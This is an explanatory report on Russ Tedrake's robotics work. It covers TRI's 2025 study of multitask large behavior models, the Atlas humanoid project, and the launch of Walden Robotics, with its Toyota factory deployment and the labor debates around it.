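A policy that learns a single task from demonstrations often fails when the lighting or the objects change. Large behavior models (LBMs) are an attempt to fix this by training one network on many tasks. By 2025 many companies were building such models, but it was unclear how much the extra tasks helped. TRI's LBM team, part of the division Tedrake headed, set out to measure this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). Rick Cory, a former student of Tedrake's, was a co-author.

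The team trained its main model on about 1,695 hours of demonstrations:

| Source | Hours |
|---|---|
| TRI, people steering real robots | 468 |
| TRI, simulation | 45 |
| TRI, people using handheld grippers | 32 |
| Public datasets from other laboratories | about 1,150 |

TRI's own data covered 532 tasks. Each demonstration came with a written instruction, and where the public data lacked one, the team used "do something useful." The robot was a pair of arms at a table, with up to six cameras. The policy could send a new command ten times a second. It planned 1.6 seconds of motion at a time and carried out half of that before planning again.

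After this pretraining, the team finetuned copies of the model, training each one further on demonstrations of a single task. It compared each copy with a baseline network of the same design trained only on that task, so any difference between the two came from the pretraining.

Robot trials are easy to bias, for example if an operator sets the objects out more carefully for a favored policy. So the team ran every policy from the same starting arrangement, in random order, and didn't tell the operator which one was running. The operator matched the objects on the table to a picture overlaid on the live camera image. The team ran 1,800 trials on real robots and over 47,000 in simulation. Each policy got 50 real runs per task and condition, or 200 simulated ones. Even with 50 runs, the margin of error for a policy that succeeds half the time is about 14 percentage points either way, compared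 with about 31 for ten runs.

The next table shows how many comparisons the finetuned model won over the baseline by a statistically significant margin. For the changed conditions, the team altered factors such as lighting, textures and camera positions in simulation, and used unfamiliar objects or a different robot station in the real trials.

| Tasks | Measure | Normal conditions | Changed conditions |
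|---|---|---|---|
| In the pretraining data, simulated | Success | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| In the pretraining data, real | Success | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| New and short, simulated | Success | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New and long, simulated | Success | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| New and long, simulated | Share of steps completed | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| New and long, real | Success | 2 of 5 | not tested |
| New and long, real | Share of steps completed | 4 of 5 | not tested |

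Most of the other comparisons showed no clear difference. Pretraining helped most when conditions changed, which matters because a robot at work will rarely meet the exact conditions it trained in. In one of the long tasks, the robot had to core an apple, take a knife out of its sheath, slice the apple, wipe the knife and put it away. Complete successes were rare on many of these tasks, so the share of steps completed is more informative than the success rate.

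Pretraining also reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a new task by a factor of three to five overall. For setting a breakfast table, a model finetuned on 15 percent of the demonstrations did better than the baseline trained on all of them. The baseline never completed the whole task. Performance on new tasks rose smoothly as the team added pretraining data.

Without finetuning, the pretrained model could do many tasks, but it was no better overall than the single-task baselines, and on real robots it was often worse. The team thinks this is partly because the model's small language component did not follow instructions reliably. Finetuning sometimes failed too. On one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the finetuned model succeeded a third of the time, and in 89 of 200 runs the robot never left its starting position.

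After the trials, the team also found a bug in the code that had scaled some of the data with the wrong numbers during pretraining. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so the team checked the effect in simulation, where the corrected model did about as well as the original in normal conditions and better in changed ones. The bug therefore probably made pretraining look slightly less useful than it is.

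A more serious limit is that the team did not train each model several times. Two training runs on the same data can produce policies of different quality, and the margins of error do not account for this. The success rates are also a poor measure of how useful the robot would be, because the team deliberately made the tasks difficult, aiming for a success rate of about 50 percent. But the comparison is much more careful than is usual in robotics, and the team warns that many papers with fewer trials may be measuring noise.

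### LBMs and vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is usually a large model, already trained on images and text, that is then trained to output robot actions. LBM is the broader term, and the TRI team counts VLAs such as Google's Gemini Robotics as LBMs. TRI's 2025 model was an LBM with only a small language component. The team expected most of its findings to hold for larger VLAs, except those on following instructions, which its early VLA prototypes already seemed to do better. Tedrake also co-authored OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, in 2024.

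### Atlas

In October 2024 TRI and Boston Dynamics agreed to develop LBMs for the Atlas humanoid. Toyota Research Institute (2024) named Tedrake and Scott Kuindersma, his colleague from MIT's DARPA challenge team, as joint leaders. The new Atlas is electric, while the one the MIT team had used was hydraulic. Cousineau, Burchfiel and Feng worked on the project for TRI. Lucas Manuelli, formerly in Tedrake's MIT group, was one of the project leads at Boston Dynamics.

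To record a demonstration, an operator wears a virtual-reality headset and sees through the robot's cameras. Trackers on the operator's chest and feet let Atlas copy steps and crouches as well as hand movements. Boston Dynamics trained the policy on these recordings, simulated data and TRI's own demonstrations. The network has 450 million parameters. Like TRI's tabletop model, it plans 1.6 seconds ahead and normally carries out half of each plan.

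The two companies released a video in August 2025 in which Atlas takes parts of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, from a cart, folds the legs and puts them on a shelf. It pulls out a bin and places other parts in it, then turns around and empties a second container into a truck. A single policy does all of this in one uncut take, although a new written instruction starts each of the three stages. While Atlas worked, researchers closed the lid of a box and slid the box across the floor, and the robot adjusted. Early versions of the policy could not recover from such problems. The team fixed this by recording demonstrations of recovery and retraining, without changing the algorithm. Boston Dynamics does not say how often the robot completes the sequence.

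Most earlier humanoids used one controller for the legs and another for the arms. On Atlas, one learned model decides where the hands, feet and torso should go, which Toyota (2025) calls "direct control of the entire robot." But the model's commands go through the same interface as the human operator's to Boston Dynamics' model predictive controller, which uses a model of the robot's physics to keep it balanced. Atlas learned the task from people, but it still relied on the kind of model-based control that Tedrake and Kuindersma had worked on at MIT.

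## Walden Robotics and his recent public views

TRI spun out Walden Robotics, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in January 2026. Tedrake left TRI to run the company and is still a professor at MIT. He told Automated that robotics now has "escape velocity." Machine learning has improved, money and talent have come in from other fields, and Chinese factories make capable robot hardware cheaply. But he doesn't think success is inevitable.

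Caproasia's *China AI Robotics Startup Walden Robotics Raised $300 Million* (2026) lists Tedrake's six co-founders, though it mistakenly calls the company Chinese. Ben Burchfiel, the chief technology officer, and Siyuan Feng worked with Tedrake on diffusion policy and on the Atlas project. Adrien Gaidon and Rares Ambrus did machine-learning research at TRI. Kerri Fetzer-Borelli is chief operating officer. Dave Johnson, the chief product officer, previously ran Dexai, a maker of kitchen robots that used Drake. He sold Dexai to Sony in 2024, according to NextView, a venture capital firm that invested in both Dexai and Walden. The head of hardware, Andy Marchese, spent more than a decade at Amazon Robotics, i-SCOOP reports.

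In The Robot Report's *Walden Robotics launches at $1.1B valuation for general-purpose robots* (2026), Tedrake says Walden's team "invented several of the core innovations" behind nearly every humanoid startup. The founders share credit for diffusion policy with Cheng Chi and Shuran Song. The company is named after Henry David Thoreau's *Walden*, and Tedrake says the name reflects the principle that technology should help people live and work with more purpose. Thoreau walked for hours a day, and Tedrake does much of his thinking while running or biking to work.

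Walden launched publicly on July 15, 2026, and announced $300 million in seed funding, usually a startup's first large investment, at a valuation of $1.1 billion. Toyota and the New York firm Deviation Capital co-led the round. Axios (2026) lists Nvidia, Boeing, Samsung Ventures and CoreWeave Ventures among the other investors. The Rundown Robotics' *Toyota's secret humanoid hits $1.1B* calls the round one of the largest seed rounds that any robotics company has disclosed. According to The Next Web's *Walden Robotics launches with $300M, and its factory humanoids have no legs*, Tedrake said that "success is not assured" and that a company has to think through the business case.

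### The robot

Walden's robot has a humanoid upper body, with two arms and a head, on a base that usually has wheels. Its hands are simple two-finger grippers. Humanoid.Guide's *Walden* reports that Tedrake uses them because they survive factory shifts better than more dexterous hands would. The page also lists a weight of 90 kilograms and a price of $120,000, but it marks the specifications as unverified. They are doubtful, since the page lists three fingers per hand and Walden doesn't sell the robot. Customers instead pay a fee to use it, because the technology is changing so quickly.

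Leaving out the legs may seem odd for someone who made his name with walking robots. Tedrake considers walking "pretty turnkey" by now, although not completely solved, and his reasons are practical:

- **Safety rules.** Factories already have safety standards for machines on wheels. The standards for walking robots are less mature.
- **Stopping.** A wheeled robot can slow down and stop more easily near people. A two-legged robot has to keep balancing even when it stands still.
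- **Power and computing.** The base has room for larger batteries and more computing hardware, and the weight of the batteries near the floor keeps the robot stable.

Tedrake also said of legged robots that people on the factory floor "don't want them yet." One exception is Toyota's own Canadian subsidiary, which hired seven two-legged Digit robots from Agility Robotics, according to TechCrunch's *Toyota hires seven Agility humanoid robots for Canadian factory*.

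### Work at a Toyota plant

At its launch, Walden described one deployment, at a Toyota plant in North America. The robots load and unload car parts, clean machinery and gather the parts a worker needs for an assembly, a task called kitting. One robot works eight-hour shifts alongside people.

Accounts differ slightly on when the robots entered production. The Next Web reports that they have been in production since February. According to Tedrake's abstract for the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL, 2026), the company started in January and put its first robot into live production "just two months later," which suggests March. The Robot Report also gives February, but adds that the robots went from first pilot to production in under two months. A pilot that began in February and became production work in March would fit most of these accounts.

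The Next Web also writes that Walden's customers span six industries, from cars to life sciences. This probably overstates its customer base, since i-SCOOP describes the same industries as initial target markets. Toyota is a customer, a lead investor and the parent of the institute Walden came from. The robots' work at Toyota's plant shows that they can do some real work, but it is weaker evidence of demand than a contract with an unconnected company would be.

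Walden puts its robots to work before they can operate entirely on their own. The abstract for a company talk, *Rapidly Deploying Useful General-Purpose Robots at Walden Robotics* (CoreWeave, 2026), describes autonomy as "a ratio that improves continuously" with data from real work and human feedback. When a robot gets stuck, it asks a person for help. Some of that help may come from remote operators, because Walden's job advertisement *Software Infrastructure* is for engineers to work on "Immersive Teleop," or remote control, and on networks with very little delay.

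Walden has not published this ratio, success rates, the number of human interventions or the cost of the work, so it is hard to judge how useful the robots are. A robot that handles one part every 30 seconds would handle 960 in an eight-hour shift. If it fails on 1 percent of them, someone has to help about ten times a shift. At 5 percent, someone has to help about every ten minutes, and the plant may save little labor. The robot's price is also only part of the cost. One person TechCrunch quoted on the Agility deal said deployment can cost "more than the price of the robot by a lot."

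### The 2026 keynote

Tedrake's keynote at the Conference on Robot Learning was titled "Learning in the factories." The conference took place in Austin in the week of November 9, according to *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026). The abstract presents the idea behind Walden, that the best AI for robots will come from a continuous cycle of deployment and learning. Tedrake writes that the company has been "testing that belief with data" and promises to discuss how performance grows with deployment, but the abstract contains no figures.

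Better performance could mean two different things. A robot that practices one job in one plant should get better at that job, much as TRI's finetuned models did. For a general-purpose robot, the more important test is whether experience in one plant reduces the training it needs for a new job elsewhere.

### Studying robots by experiment

Much of Tedrake's earlier work at MIT was about proving that a controller works, but no such proof exists for a large behavior model. Tedrake told Automated that machine learning works far better than theory can explain, so engineers have become "almost like behavioral scientists," who build a system and then run experiments to learn why it behaves as it does.

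He thinks roboticists have an advantage over biologists in studying intelligence. A roboticist has the code, can measure activity throughout the network, and can change the training data and rerun the experiment, while a biologist has to probe a fruit fly. He wants to know why such a simple training method finds good solutions and, more practically, which data teaches a robot the most with the least computing. He would teach students the same way, by giving them code that trains a two-legged robot to walk and asking them to work out why it succeeds.

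Tedrake thinks engineers should keep adding data and computing, but he also wants to understand the results. Some people in the field think such understanding is unnecessary and that more data and computing will be enough. Tedrake wants it partly for his own peace of mind and partly because progress may stall one day, and a deeper understanding could then help.

Experiments give a weaker kind of assurance than his earlier proofs did, because a trial covers only the conditions that somebody thought to test.

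### Scaling and the shortage of robot data

Tedrake says of robot learning, "I don't think we've seen the limits of scaling yet." He has seen the field underestimate scaling before. Reinforcement learning once took up a third of his robotics class, but he gradually dropped it because students doubted that it would ever work on a large scale. It later did, once computing power had grown enough.

Others in the field agree. Generalist AI, co-founded by Tedrake's former student Pete Florence, says its robot models improve predictably with more data and larger networks (Hernández Dalas, 2026, *Generalist raises $400M to scale its general-purpose AI models*). Generalist has an interest in that result, but performance also improved steadily with more data in TRI's 2025 study. The essayist Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robot learning to follow the same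 path as language models, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning in simulation afterward.

Tedrake expects deployment to supply much of the data. As robots become more capable, he expects more of them to be put to work, where they will collect data that makes the next robots more capable. Vedder's account of language models points to a possible weakness in this plan. More web text kept improving those models because nearly every new page contained something new. A robot that loads the same part all day records little that is new, so the variety of jobs may matter more than the number of hours.

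Many roboticists think the main obstacle is a shortage of data, since robots have far less of it than language models do. Tedrake thinks this comparison is misleading because a robot model does not have to start from nothing. His argument runs as follows:

1. Companies have already spent enormous sums training models on video, images and text.
2. Give one of the latest video models a photograph of a robot, ask for a video of it doing a delicate task, and the result will be fairly good. The model therefore already knows a lot about how objects and robots move.
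3. What it lacks is one more kind of output, the robot's actions.
4. Robot data only has to teach the model that output, which should take far less data than teaching it about the world.

He compares the robot data to a bridge. For example, if an engineer has simulated data of a robot arm, adding ordinary video of the same arm helps the model connect the simulation to what it has learned from video. He would use almost every source of data, including simulation, simple handheld grippers and video from a person's point of view, and then filter it carefully. When the interviewer said that Generalist had scrapped its own model and started from scratch, Tedrake replied, "I would not throw away the base model."

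The second step is the weakest. A video can look right without containing the forces that factory work depends on, such as how hard to squeeze a part or when a plug has clicked into place. TRI's 2025 study measured the benefit of training on other robot tasks, not of starting from a video model, so it does not settle the question. Other developers are still taking a similar approach. The Rundown Robotics describes a model from Robbyant that predicts both how a scene will change and what the robot should do.

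### Amplifying workers

Tedrake's stated aim is "amplifying, not replacing people." He says he learned it from working with Toyota, and he links it to Japan's tradition of lifetime employment. He told Automated that he didn't join an existing company partly because he wants to influence how robots change work.

Tedrake expects physical work to change as software engineering has. Expert programmers now get much more done with AI tools, and beginners can build things they couldn't before. Skilled craftspeople could gain in the same way. He also sees the danger for "a culture that distributes wealth through labor," in which many people get their sense of worth from their jobs. He says he spends a lot of time with labor economists and with people whose work robots may affect, but he did not tell Automated what he had learned from them.

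His company's interests partly conflict with this view, because Walden makes money when a factory pays for a robot's work. NextView, explaining its investment, describes the physical world as "where most of humanity's labor still happens." Walden says its robots are for industries with labor shortages, and a robot need not replace anyone at a plant that cannot fill its jobs. But people already load parts and assemble kits for a living, and Walden has not said what happened to the workers who used to do those jobs at the Toyota plant. The comparison with software is also weak in one respect, because a programmer usually directs the AI tool, whereas in a factory the employer rents the robot and decides whether it helps a worker or takes over the job.

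Hyundai's union in South Korea is demanding binding terms on humanoid robots, whereas Tedrake has so far offered workers only a principle. The union wants no humanoids put on production lines without an agreement between workers and management, and it wants workers' incomes protected. In July 2026, after 11 rounds of wage talks had failed, about 40,000 members backed a three-day partial strike in which workers left two hours early, according to The Rundown Robotics, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The strike was over pay as well as robots. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics and plans to put 25,000 Atlas humanoids in its factories, starting in 2028 with kitting in its US plants, the same kind of work that Walden's robots do now.

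Tedrake did not bring up AI alignment, regulation or wider risks from AI in the Automated interview, and he has made no well-known statement about them.
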